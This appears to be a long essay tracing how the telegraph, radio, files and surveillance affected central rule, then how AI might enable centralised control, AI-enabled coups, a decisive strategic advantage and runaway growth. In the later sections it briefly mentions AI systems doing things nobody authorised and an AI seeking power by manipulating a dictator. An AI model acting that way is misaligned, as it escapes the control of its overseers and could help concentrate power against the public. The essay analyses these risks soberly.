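The electric telegraph is the best test of whether faster messages enlarge empires, because it sped up messages but not armies. Between the 1850s and 1870, the time needed to send a message between Britain and India fell from weeks to hours, while soldiers still spent weeks at sea. If slow messages were the limit on the size of empires, a state covering the whole planet became possible in the nineteenth century.

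### From months to hours

India was Britain's most important colony, and the two countries exchanged mail by every new method as it appeared. The historian Daniel Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, gives these times for a message in one direction:

| Date | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| before the 1830s | sailing ship around Africa | 4 to 6 months |
| 1830 | first steamer from Bombay to Suez, then overland and by sea | 59 days |
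| 1850s | regular steamers and the crossing of Egypt | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 1865 | telegraph line through the Ottoman Empire | 6 days on average |
| 1870 | submarine cable | 6 hours |
| 1900 | submarine cable | 1 to 2 hours |

The 1865 line crossed many borders, and operators who knew little English often garbled the messages. The 1870 cable gave Britain a route it controlled from end to end. By the early 1890s British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine cables. In 1902 a cable across the Pacific joined Canada to Australia and New Zealand, so a message could go around the world through stations on British territory.

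Going from five months to six hours is a 600-fold increase in speed. In the reach model, that multiplies the area a ruler can control by 600², or 360,000, so the model no longer limits that area on Earth.

The British Empire grew at least as fast in the half-century before any cable crossed an ocean as in the half-century that followed. It held 23 Mm² in 1850, 30 in 1900 and about 35 around 1920. In 1800 it was not among the three largest states on Taagepera's list, the third of which held 13.5 Mm², so it must have gained at least 9.5 Mm² by 1850, compared with 7 between 1850 and 1900. Much of its last expansion was territory that Germany and the Ottoman Empire lost in the First World War.

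The British Empire then broke up, although communication kept improving. Most of Ireland left in 1922, India and Pakistan in 1947, and most of the African colonies between 1957 and 1968. Taagepera and Nemčok's chapter *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)* puts the share of the Earth's dry land ruled from Europe at 64 per cent in 1925 and 21 per cent now, most of it in Siberia. Britain held more than half of its maximum area for only 110 years, about as long as the Xiongnu did, nomads of the Asian steppe who sent messages on horseback.

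Steam also shortened the journeys of the soldiers needed to carry out orders. By 1913 the voyage from England to Bombay took 21 days, and a passenger who took the train to southern Italy and boarded there could arrive in 13. This put India within the 14 days that Marchetti and Ausubel regard as the limit of an empire, but Britain still lost it in 1947.

A better objection is that Britain's rivals had telegraphs too. The governments in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg could all direct distant troops by wire, and none could absorb the others. Slow messages may therefore have held back earlier empires, even though faster ones did not produce a world state. But this defence of the communication argument weakens its last step, the claim that better communication leads to a single centre of power.

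Owning the cable network gave Britain an advantage over its rivals. In August 1914 it cut Germany's undersea cables, which forced German messages onto routes that the British could monitor or block. Reddy, in a blog post that compares the cables with AI, attributes this leverage to the high cost of building a network and to Britain's control of landing sites and repair ships. He argues that it faded once radio and rival cables gave other countries an alternative. The post is an opinion piece without measurements, but the sequence of events supports his argument. The advantage helped Britain win a war, but even at its height it did not let Britain govern the other great powers.

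### London and its governors

Even if the telegraph did little to enlarge the empire, it could still have let London decide more of what happened within it. The first evidence comes from inside India, where the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, wrote in 1854 that Calcutta and Bombay had exchanged messages in less than a day, when the same exchange would once have taken a month. Only the main lines were complete when Indian soldiers in British service rebelled in 1857, but a correspondent of *The Times* judged that, without the telegraph, the British commander would have lost the effect of half his force.

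London could do little at first, because news of the outbreak took forty days to arrive. The commanders in India already had troops within reach, and faster messages help most in that situation. But nobody can know how the war would have gone without the telegraph. Headrick attributes the revolt's failure largely to the fact that it never spread from Hindustan, in the north, to Bengal, the south or the west.

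London had to supervise its governor in southern Africa without a direct telegraph cable. The Treasury refused to subsidise one in 1873. A private company then agreed to lay a line from Aden by the end of 1875, but in May 1876 the connection was still missing and the Colonial Office raised it with the Treasury again. Telegrams therefore went part of the way by ship. Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner for southern Africa, sent one on 5 November 1878 that reached London on 23 November, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 27 March 1879 vol 244 c1852*).

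Frere wanted to end the independence of the Zulu kingdom. The British government, already worried about Russia and Afghanistan, wanted to avoid a war. The colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, told Frere so in a November 1878 letter quoted in BBC's *Zulu*. Messages took at least 18 days each way, so Frere had to wait at least five weeks for an answer to any question. He sent the Zulu king an ultimatum in December, and British troops invaded on 11 January 1879.

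In Hansard's *HC Deb 11 March 1879 vol 244 c629*, the opposition politician Joseph Chamberlain said Frere had started the war without waiting for the government's assent. Hicks Beach replied that he was not quite prepared to endorse that description. Eight days later the government censured Frere but left him in his post, and a motion in Hansard's *HC Deb 28 March 1879 vol 244 cc1991-2090* criticised it for keeping him there.

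Hicks Beach told the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph, and did not know whether he could with one. That same autumn Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, disobeyed London even though he had a working cable. The government had telegraphed him to delay a mission to Kabul while it waited for Russia to answer a protest. Lytton sent the mission anyway, through the Khyber Pass, and Afghan officers turned it back. Disraeli was furious, but his cabinet then approved the war that Lytton wanted. Once a governor has acted, his government may find it less damaging to support him than to back down in public.

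Governors could also use the cable to put pressure on London. In May 1899 Alfred Milner, Frere's successor at the Cape, telegraphed a dispatch that compared the British residents of the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic, to the serfs of ancient Sparta. He meant it to be published to win support for intervention. War began that October. London received his account within hours but still depended on him for much of what it knew about the Transvaal.

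These governors are well known because they defied or manoeuvred their superiors, so we can't tell from their cases how often others obeyed. The cable's main effect may have been that officials who had once used their own judgement began routinely asking for instructions. The British government evidently thought closer supervision was worth paying for, since it helped to fund a cable that reached Durban, in Natal, at the end of 1879.

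### Conquest before fast messages

European states also conquered much of the world before their messages became faster. By 1818 the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, dominated most of India. A letter home took four to six months, and the sender could wait a year or two for an answer. Spain had governed Mexico and Peru with similar delays since the sixteenth century.

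In 1978 Taagepera explained this as a race between conquest and the diffusion of technology. When technology improves slowly, a conqueror has only a small advantage, and his neighbours can copy his weapons before he gets far. Taagepera suggests that, from about 1600, European technology improved so quickly that conquest outran diffusion. The farther the Europeans went from where new weapons and methods appeared, the less the people they met knew about these advances. Conquest therefore became easier with distance, whereas in the reach model distance only makes territory harder to hold.

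In this account, Europeans owed their empires more to the weakness of others than to their own ability to govern. As technology continued to spread, the conquered could resist on more equal terms, and the colonial empires broke up, except for Russia's. One example of such resistance is Ethiopia's victory over Italy at Adwa in 1896, won by an army that had bought large numbers of modern rifles. Separately, Taagepera thinks the telegraph, radio and aircraft may have raised the size below which the largest states are unlikely to shrink.

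The 2024 book dates the new phase from 1800 instead, and attributes the growth of the largest states to faster communication by steamship and telegraph. The later date has some support: *The Last Rider Empires (1200 to 1800)* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) notes that Spain had the only truly large overseas empire before 1750, when those of Britain, France and Portugal were still modest.

But steam mail from India began only in 1830, and Britain had acquired about two-thirds of its maximum area by 1850. Russia had also reached most of its eventual size while it still relied on horses. The 1978 explanation fits these dates better. It also accounts for the collapse of the colonial empires, which faster messages cannot explain.

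It is hard to test, however, because Taagepera has no measure of the technological gap between conquerors and conquered. Military technology cannot be the whole explanation. India gained independence without defeating the British army, and many African colonies gained theirs with hardly any modern weapons. In India, the printing press, the railway, the post and the telegraph mattered more, and the British had introduced most of them.

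### How the ruled used the same network

*Imagined Communities* (1983), by the political scientist Benedict Anderson, is the best-known account of how print can turn strangers into a nation. Anderson calls a nation "imagined" because its members never meet most of the others, yet think of themselves as belonging together.

His explanation begins with the book trade. Early printers in Europe sold mainly to people who read Latin, a small market that soon filled up. They then looked for buyers who read only their own language. Separate editions for every dialect would not have been profitable, so printers used a few standard forms that speakers of related dialects could understand. Later, newspaper readers who shared a language read about the same events on the same day, and each knew that thousands of others were reading about them too.

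These reading publics were larger than a province but smaller than the old Latin-reading world. If Anderson is right, print helped people unite on the scale of a nation and made it harder for them to unite on a larger one. But printing spread through Europe from the 1450s, some three centuries before the national revolutions he begins with, so it can't have been enough on its own to produce nationalism.

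India fits the theory only partly, because the first people to think of themselves as Indians shared English, their rulers' language. Headrick writes that until the 1880s most people in the subcontinent identified with their caste, religion, language or region. The idea of a common Indian identity then began to spread among English-speaking clerks and junior officials, who had faced the same racial discrimination and could keep in touch across the country by post, telegraph and rail.

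Britain opened these steamer and cable networks to paying customers from the start because they cost far more than the government could afford. Persia and Rome had kept their courier services for official use. India had 700 post offices in 1854 and almost 13,000 in 1900. Telegrams inside the country were cheap enough for the Indian middle class.

The political effects were clear by 1905. A boycott of British goods began in Calcutta after the viceroy, Lord Curzon, announced that he would divide Bengal. The government had recently cut the price of press telegrams, which helped news of the boycott reach other provinces. The movement spread there, unlike the revolt of 1857, which had stayed within one region. In the same months, Indian newspapers celebrated Japan's victories over Russia as proof that an Asian nation could defeat a European one.

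Censorship came late and worked poorly. Under press laws passed in 1908 and 1910, the authorities penalised 350 presses and 300 newspapers by 1919 and stopped many others from opening. But there were too many small presses for the staff to watch, and most of the government's employees were English-speaking Indians who sympathised with the nationalists. Faster communication had not solved the principal-agent problem. In one respect it had made the problem worse, because more of the state's agents now identified with its opponents.

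Mohandas Gandhi later toured India by rail and edited several newspapers, while the Indian National Congress, the main independence party, directed its regional offices by letter and telegram. During the Second World War, Congress supporters cut telegraph wires and distributed leaflets by courier, and Britain kept control of India only through harsh military rule.

Headrick concludes that the new means of communication made Indian nationalism possible. This may be too strong, since most of Spanish America broke away by the 1820s without railways or telegraphs. But the Indian case shows that a network built to strengthen an empire can also make the empire much easier to organise against.

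Radio reached people who couldn't read newspapers. During Algeria's war of independence, the rebels began broadcasting from outside the country in 1956. The French authorities jammed the signal and restricted the sale of radio sets.

### A test of radio's effect

A medium's influence on politics is usually hard to measure, because popular movements also attract more coverage. Germany is an unusually good test, because control of its radio changed hands while the country was still holding elections. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with and without good reception as the content of the broadcasts changed.

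German radio carried little politics until 1929, when the government added pro-government news and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. Hitler took control of the stations when he became chancellor in January 1933, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete. Adena and colleagues used subscription records and estimated signal strength from the power and location of transmitters. They compared changes in the Nazi vote across places, so that lasting differences between towns would not distort the result.

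The study found that radio helped whoever controlled it. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2 per cent of the vote, and would have won an estimated 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9 per cent, and would have won an estimated 41.0 per cent if radio had been switched off that January. The second difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the November 1932 election. These national estimates are less certain than the local comparisons behind them, because they assume that the rest of the campaign would have gone the same way.

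After the Nazis had consolidated power, their broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. The effect was strongest where antisemitism had a long history, one measure of which was whether a place had seen pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–50. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. If radio had only signalled that attacks would go unpunished, it should not have reduced hostility anywhere, so it must have changed some listeners' minds, sometimes against the regime's message.

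### Dictatorships with telephones and files

In the twentieth century, dictatorships combined radio with telephones and files on individuals. The Soviet Union introduced internal passports in 1932, which tied people to a registered address, and the Communist Party used personnel files to appoint and remove officials across the country.

This let Moscow direct violence in great detail. In July 1937 a secret police order gave each region a quota of people to shoot or imprison, about 270,000 in all. Regional chiefs asked for higher quotas, often by telegram, and Moscow usually agreed. By late 1938 their tribunals had sentenced about 767,000 people under the order, about half of them to death. A ruler who relied on couriers could also have ordered massacres, but could hardly have adjusted the numbers for dozens of distant provinces from week to week. The quotas also rewarded officials for the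 number of cases they closed, whether or not the victims had done anything.

The same technology did much less for Moscow's control over other communist states. Stalin could reach Belgrade by wire as easily as a Soviet province, but Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, had his own army and police. When the two men quarrelled in 1948, Stalin could not remove Tito. Like the Persian kings, Stalin needed soldiers who would obey him rather than their local commander.

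Meanwhile, the number of independent states kept rising. Telephones, police files and radio stations were useful to small governments as well as large ones, and newly independent states often inherited them from the colonial power. Many countries could therefore centralise their administration while control of territory became less concentrated worldwide.

East Germany took surveillance further than almost any other state. By 1989 its security ministry, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for about 16 million people, or one for every 180. (Imperial China had one ranked official for every 15,000 people.) The Stasi also had well over 150,000 informers, and its surviving records fill more than 100 kilometres of shelves. People had to listen to the recorded calls, write the reports and search the files, so closer surveillance needed more staff.

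Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that West German television made its East German viewers more satisfied with life under communism, probably because they watched it mainly for entertainment.

The East German regime fell even though the Stasi had reported to its leaders in 1989 how discontented people were. Some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not fire on them, and the Soviet troops stationed in the country stayed in their barracks.

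## How AI could loosen the limits on central rule

Messages already travel almost instantly, but other limits on central rule remain. A central government can examine only a small part of what its officials report, and much of what matters in a province never gets into a report. Rulers also need people willing to carry out their orders, and by October 1989 East Germany's leaders could no longer count on having them. AI might loosen all these limits, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

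### What a capital has time to examine

Suppose a country has 1,400 districts, and each district's governor sends the capital a 2,000-word report every day. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so 24 clerks could read every report once. Catching a governor's lie takes more work, because the clerks have to compare his report with the others. There are 979,300 pairs of reports, and at 16 minutes a pair, comparing them all each day would take more than 32,000 clerks.

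Language models can do this kind of reading, and a government can increase how much they do by buying more computers. The Stasi needed employees to listen to the calls it recorded, but software can now transcribe and search such calls. AI could therefore let a central government notice far more than any past bureaucracy could.

The difficulty would be following up on the reports the software flags. If it flagged one pair in a hundred, the capital would have almost 10,000 suspicious cases a day. Officials could check them by hand and fall behind, or let the software act on them without human review.

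Software companies already face a version of this choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. Total pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

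The company coped mainly by having AI check the proposals. The share of proposals that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Humans also looked less closely. The share of proposals on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

He and colleagues conclude that human attention becomes the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. But their data also show a company that got past the bottleneck by checking less, with no obvious harm so far. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. This measure would miss defects that take longer to appear, and the company was unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited access to the tools and many new projects.

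A government that did the same would be taking a bigger risk. Programmers can test code before they release it and can often reverse a bad change quickly, but a government can't test an arrest in advance or give back the years someone spent in prison.

AI reviewers may not relieve the people in charge, either. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Those who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI. When asked how their own reviewing had changed, 71 per cent said they now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent.

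A ruler might want a similar division of labour, in which he sets the aims and machines handle the details. He would then see only the information the machines passed on to him, so he would have the same principal-agent problem with software that rulers had with governors. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said she expects people to have little choice but to rely on AI to pick out what deserves attention, because events will move too fast for anyone to follow without it.

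### Knowledge that never reaches the capital

Even a central government that could read everything would know only what somebody had recorded. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Little of this survives in statistics, because a statistician has to treat things as identical to add them up, and the differences he ignores may be the ones that matter. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

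He also explained how people on the spot can coordinate without a planner. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users all over the world economise on it. Hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

AI weakens part of Hayek's argument. A language model can work directly from descriptions, photographs and sensor readings, so a central office no longer has to turn every report into a statistic. Hayek conceded that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as the market.

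In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that twentieth-century dictatorships collected more information in one place than their officials could process. AI may turn this weakness into a strength, since machine learning usually improves with more data. Harari also warns that an AI system seeking power in a dictatorship would have to manipulate only one person, the dictator.

But more computing power does not help with knowledge that people cannot express or will not reveal. A shopkeeper may not know what she would pay for a second freezer until somebody offers her one. Her supplier may know the lowest price he would accept but have good reason to keep it secret.

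*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that machine learning appeals to autocrats because it seems to show them what their subjects think without the risks of elections or open debate. But citizens who fear punishment watch what they say, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. An AI system trained on such data may lead a ruler to believe that failing policies are working. If he acts on that belief, he produces more data with the same bias.

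Rulers have made terrible decisions based on such reports without AI. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, officials claimed a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes, but the real figure was about 200 million. The state requisitioned grain as if the claims were true, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested the argument about distorted data in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Using Chinese censorship data, he found that AI censors less accurately where there has already been more censorship and repression, because people have stopped posting the material it would learn from. Accuracy fell furthest in crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. Adding data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped. This counts against a world dictatorship lasting, since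 there would be no free societies left to supply that data.

Fear distorts some kinds of data much less than others, though. A satellite can photograph a failed harvest whatever the governor reports. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with how much light countries emit at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A ruler could use the same method to check the growth figures his provinces report.

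Hayek was also writing about how to run an economy well, which a government doesn't have to do to stay in power. It can waste half its steel and still last for decades if it finds out early who is organising against it.

### Surveillance and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI can loosen the limits on central rule comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with news reports of unrest. They found that local governments bought more after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

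Protests often die down anyway, so comparing unrest before and after the police bought AI could not have shown whether the AI reduced it. The study therefore used the weather, which affects how many people protest but is unrelated to what the police have bought. In places that had already bought more AI for public security, weather that favours protest produced less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers.

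News reports may miss protests, especially where the authorities are also tightening control in other ways. Fewer protests also do not mean that people are happier with the government. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities demanded an end to the Covid lockdowns, despite one of the densest camera networks in the world. The police used phone data and cameras to find some of the protesters, but the government abandoned the lockdown policy within weeks.

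Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who don't oppose it. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) studied an earlier Chinese programme of digital surveillance. Where it was in place, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who can identify his opponents has less need to keep the whole population reasonably content.

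Language models extend surveillance from faces to the meaning of what people write. A filter that searches for forbidden words misses criticism phrased as a joke or a historical allusion, but a language model can often recognise it. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a model meant to flag politically sensitive posts in Chinese, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. The leaked data doesn't show how well the system worked.

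OpenAI has published evidence of demand for such tools. In October 2025 it reported that users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies had asked ChatGPT to help plan systems for monitoring social media and tracking the movements of Uyghurs. In February 2026 it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose notes referred to hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts in a campaign against government critics. If the notes are accurate, this kind of work still takes many people. None of these reports measures an effect on unrest, so Beraja's study of an older technology remains the strongest evidence that AI helps a government keep control.

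### Doing without willing people

Organisations also have trouble growing because their members want different things. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that this is much of the reason companies stop growing at a certain size. Managers have to monitor staff, audit accounts and settle disputes, and the cost of this work grows faster than the number of people.

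Dai imagines a company in which every worker is a copy of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. If all the copies followed the chief executive's intentions, they could ask one another for information and trust the answers, which would remove nearly all the losses from conflicting aims. He thinks some countries might put their whole economy under one such system and then outcompete countries that refused.

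A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose each of n workers adds b to output, and each pair of workers causes c in losses through friction. There are about n²/2 pairs, so net output is

bn − cn²/2

This is highest when n = b/c. If conflicting aims cause nine-tenths of the friction, removing them makes the best size ten times as large, but the remaining tenth still sets a limit. If they cause half, the best size only doubles.

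In the comments on Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested that other causes of friction might matter just as much as conflicting aims. When he worked in large companies, his difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand, not that he disagreed with it. Copies of one AI system would still have to tell one another what they had learned. Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which each division runs like a separate company and the chief executive intervenes only on the rare occasions when coordination is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure and warned against predicting the future from theory, noting that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets.

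A state run on Hanson's plan would need little administrative centralisation, because most decisions would stay in the provinces, but the ruler could still hold all the power. Hayek's man on the spot has interests of his own, so a ruler who lets him decide gives away some power. A copy of the ruler's AI system could use the same local knowledge to pursue the ruler's aims. If such copies existed, Hayek's case for local decisions would no longer be a reason to expect dispersed power.

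*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. Coups have needed people to cooperate, and some have failed when people refused. In March 1920 troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and workers began a general strike. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed.

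If AI systems ran the ministries and did the fighting, plotters would not need civil servants or commandos. Hidden loyalties would not be necessary, since a government might openly build military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, and the head of state could then use it against the legislature. Partial automation could also be enough. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power after persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

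AI could also make a coup harder. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A system that did this reliably would be harder to bribe or frighten than a soldier. So AI will not necessarily end refusals. Much depends on who writes its instructions and who can change them later.

A ruler would also need AI systems that reliably did what he wanted, and current ones sometimes do things that nobody authorised. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a plotter would have to trust AI to take power for him, and could not easily use humans to keep the AI under control at the same time.

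A further risk is that a thousand copies of one AI system may well make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand human governors are unlikely to do. An enemy who learns how to deceive one copy can also deceive them all. Four copies would therefore be a much weaker check on one another than the four record-keepers in an Inca village.

### The same tools for citizens and small states

Cheap AI can also help people resist a central power. Many people may dislike a government without knowing how many others do, or what they could all agree to demand instead. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said AI tools might let the majority coordinate much more quickly and become more powerful than it has ever been. 80,000 Hours adds that AI could make direct democracy more practical by helping to combine people's preferences.

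Some experimental evidence supports this. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI system read the opinions of small groups in Britain and write statements that each group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The advantage was modest and nothing important was at stake, but one system could do the same for thousands of groups at once.

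AI can also do the work of staff that an opposition movement cannot afford. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. A propaganda ministry could use the same ability, just as German radio helped whoever controlled it. But a government can already hire as many canvassers as it wants, so a poor movement may gain more from AI.

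Opposition groups have begun to use AI to get around repression, but in Pakistan and Venezuela this has not brought them to power. In December 2023 the party of Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, Imran Khan, held an online rally at which an AI imitation of his voice delivered a speech. Candidates backed by the party won more seats than any other group in the election two months later, but did not form a government. After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, journalists had AI-generated presenters read the news so that the police could not identify and arrest the people behind it. President Nicolás Maduro nevertheless began a new term the following January.

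Nepal shows how quickly people can organise even without AI. In September 2025 the government banned most large social media platforms, and protesters forced the prime minister to resign within a week. Thousands of them then met on Discord, a chat service, to debate and vote on who should lead an interim government. The candidate they chose took office a few days later. AI that translated and summarised such debates might let many more people take part, including those who do not share a language.

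Small states could gain as well. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and cannot employ specialists in every subject its larger neighbours negotiate on. AI systems could draft its treaties, check its customs records and look for illegal fishing in satellite images. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, this would lower the fixed cost of running a state, which allows more and smaller states to survive.

These benefits depend on access, and most users rent AI from a few companies, which can read their requests or cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, but running one for a whole country takes chips that only a few firms can make. A government can also join an opposition's discussions or flood them with fake members. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that autocrats already stay in power partly by suppressing unions and religious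 groups and setting people against one another, and that AI threatens to weaken civil society further. Hadshar points out that a tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help people plan a coup.

Good organisation also gives people more power when their rulers depend on work they can refuse to do. The Indian National Congress could make India hard to govern because Britain relied on Indian clerks, railway workers and soldiers. While governments still depend on people, cheap AI may well help the ruled more than their rulers, as the telegraph eventually did in India. But the ruled would lose that advantage if AI systems could staff the offices and the army.

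## How a lead in AI could become dominance

If AI helped every government equally, none would become dominant, so one power would need a large lead in AI over the others to dominate them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has this advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

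The definition is about what the leader could do, but a leader may hold back or misjudge its own strength. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but this did not lead to a world government. Some people in the West, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The US government never made the threat, and it is doubtful that the threat would have worked. In 1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe.

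A lead in AI might become decisive if the leader's systems improve so fast that rivals have no time to respond, or if its economy grows until it is much larger than all the others combined.

### A sudden jump in capability

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and each will work ten times as fast once its AI can do the research. By the time the rival reaches that point, three months after the leader, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. Both then advance at the same pace, so the rival is still three months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large as before.

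Bostrom's 2014 argument depended on how fast AI advances compared with the delay between one project and the next. If the step from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it takes days or weeks, one project will probably complete it before the next begins it. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

AI already does part of the work of building AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude models write 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. This figure does not measure how much faster the research goes, because people may still choose what to build and wait for the results of experiments.

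In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what would make AI progress keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of computers and other outside inputs stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, more capable AI adds to research effort, the extra effort improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI more capable. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three elasticities exceeds one.

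They quantify this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI models. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. That is three-fifths of the threshold, so each point gained leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to 0.36 of another, and so on. On these figures, the total comes to 2.5 points, including the original one, so feedback more than doubles the initial gain before dying away.

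The 9 per cent comes from weak data. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic has reported a gain of about four times among its own staff. Both are people's estimates of their own work. Cunningham and colleagues think the percentage has been rising, so it could soon pass the threshold. Two of them write in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

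A shortage of chips for experiments could slow even a strong loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If AI produces ideas faster than the available chips can test them, extra ideas will help little. AI might also become very good at optimising other AI systems without improving as much at anything else. Its developer would then have a large lead in one narrow skill, which might not give it much power over other states.

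### Outgrowing everyone else

When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size never changes. If one is twice as large as the other and both grow by 3 per cent a year, it will still be twice as large in a century.

This is no longer true if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to output Y. With suitable units,

dY/dt = Y², which gives Y = Y₀/(1 − Y₀t)

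where Y₀ is output at the start. Two economies that begin at 2 and 1 then develop as follows:

| Time t | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The larger economy becomes infinite at t = 0.5, so the formula can describe a real economy only for a while. The smaller economy has then reached 2, the larger one's starting size. It follows the same path half a unit of time later, and becomes insignificant by comparison only because the path gets so steep. If growth later stopped at some physical limit, the smaller economy would reach the same limit soon afterwards.

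Davidson bases his argument on growth of this kind. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could manufacture workers too, and they would produce still more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much. For one country to end up with nearly all of world output, economies would eventually have to double every couple of years, compared with about every 30 years in recent history.

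The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries trade freely with one another, they behave like a single economy three times as large as America's. With starting sizes of 1 and 3, America's share in the equation above falls from 25 per cent to under 5 per cent by t = 0.3. A country that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore has to begin with more than half of world output.

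Davidson thinks the United States could turn its lead in AI into dominance. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take America to about 70 per cent. (America's share is now about 25 per cent, and if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73 per cent.) The comparison supports his argument only weakly, since Britain started from a tiny share and never came close to half. A bloc could reach dominance more easily, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

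The leader would also have to give up some trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Shares of world output stay the same, so a leader with more than half could still outgrow the rest. He expects a gradual separation to do less economic damage, and thinks the leader might be able to use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that preserves its advantage.

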